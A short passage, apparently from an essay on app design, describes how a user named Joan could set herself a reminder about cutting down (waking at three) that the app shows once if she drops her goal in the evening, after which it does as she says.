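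Joan can deal with that herself if the app lets her plan for it. One morning, she could write a reminder of why she wants to cut down, such as "You wake at three and you hate it," and ask the app to show it to her once whenever she tries to drop the goal after seven in the evening. After showing it, the app would do as she says.
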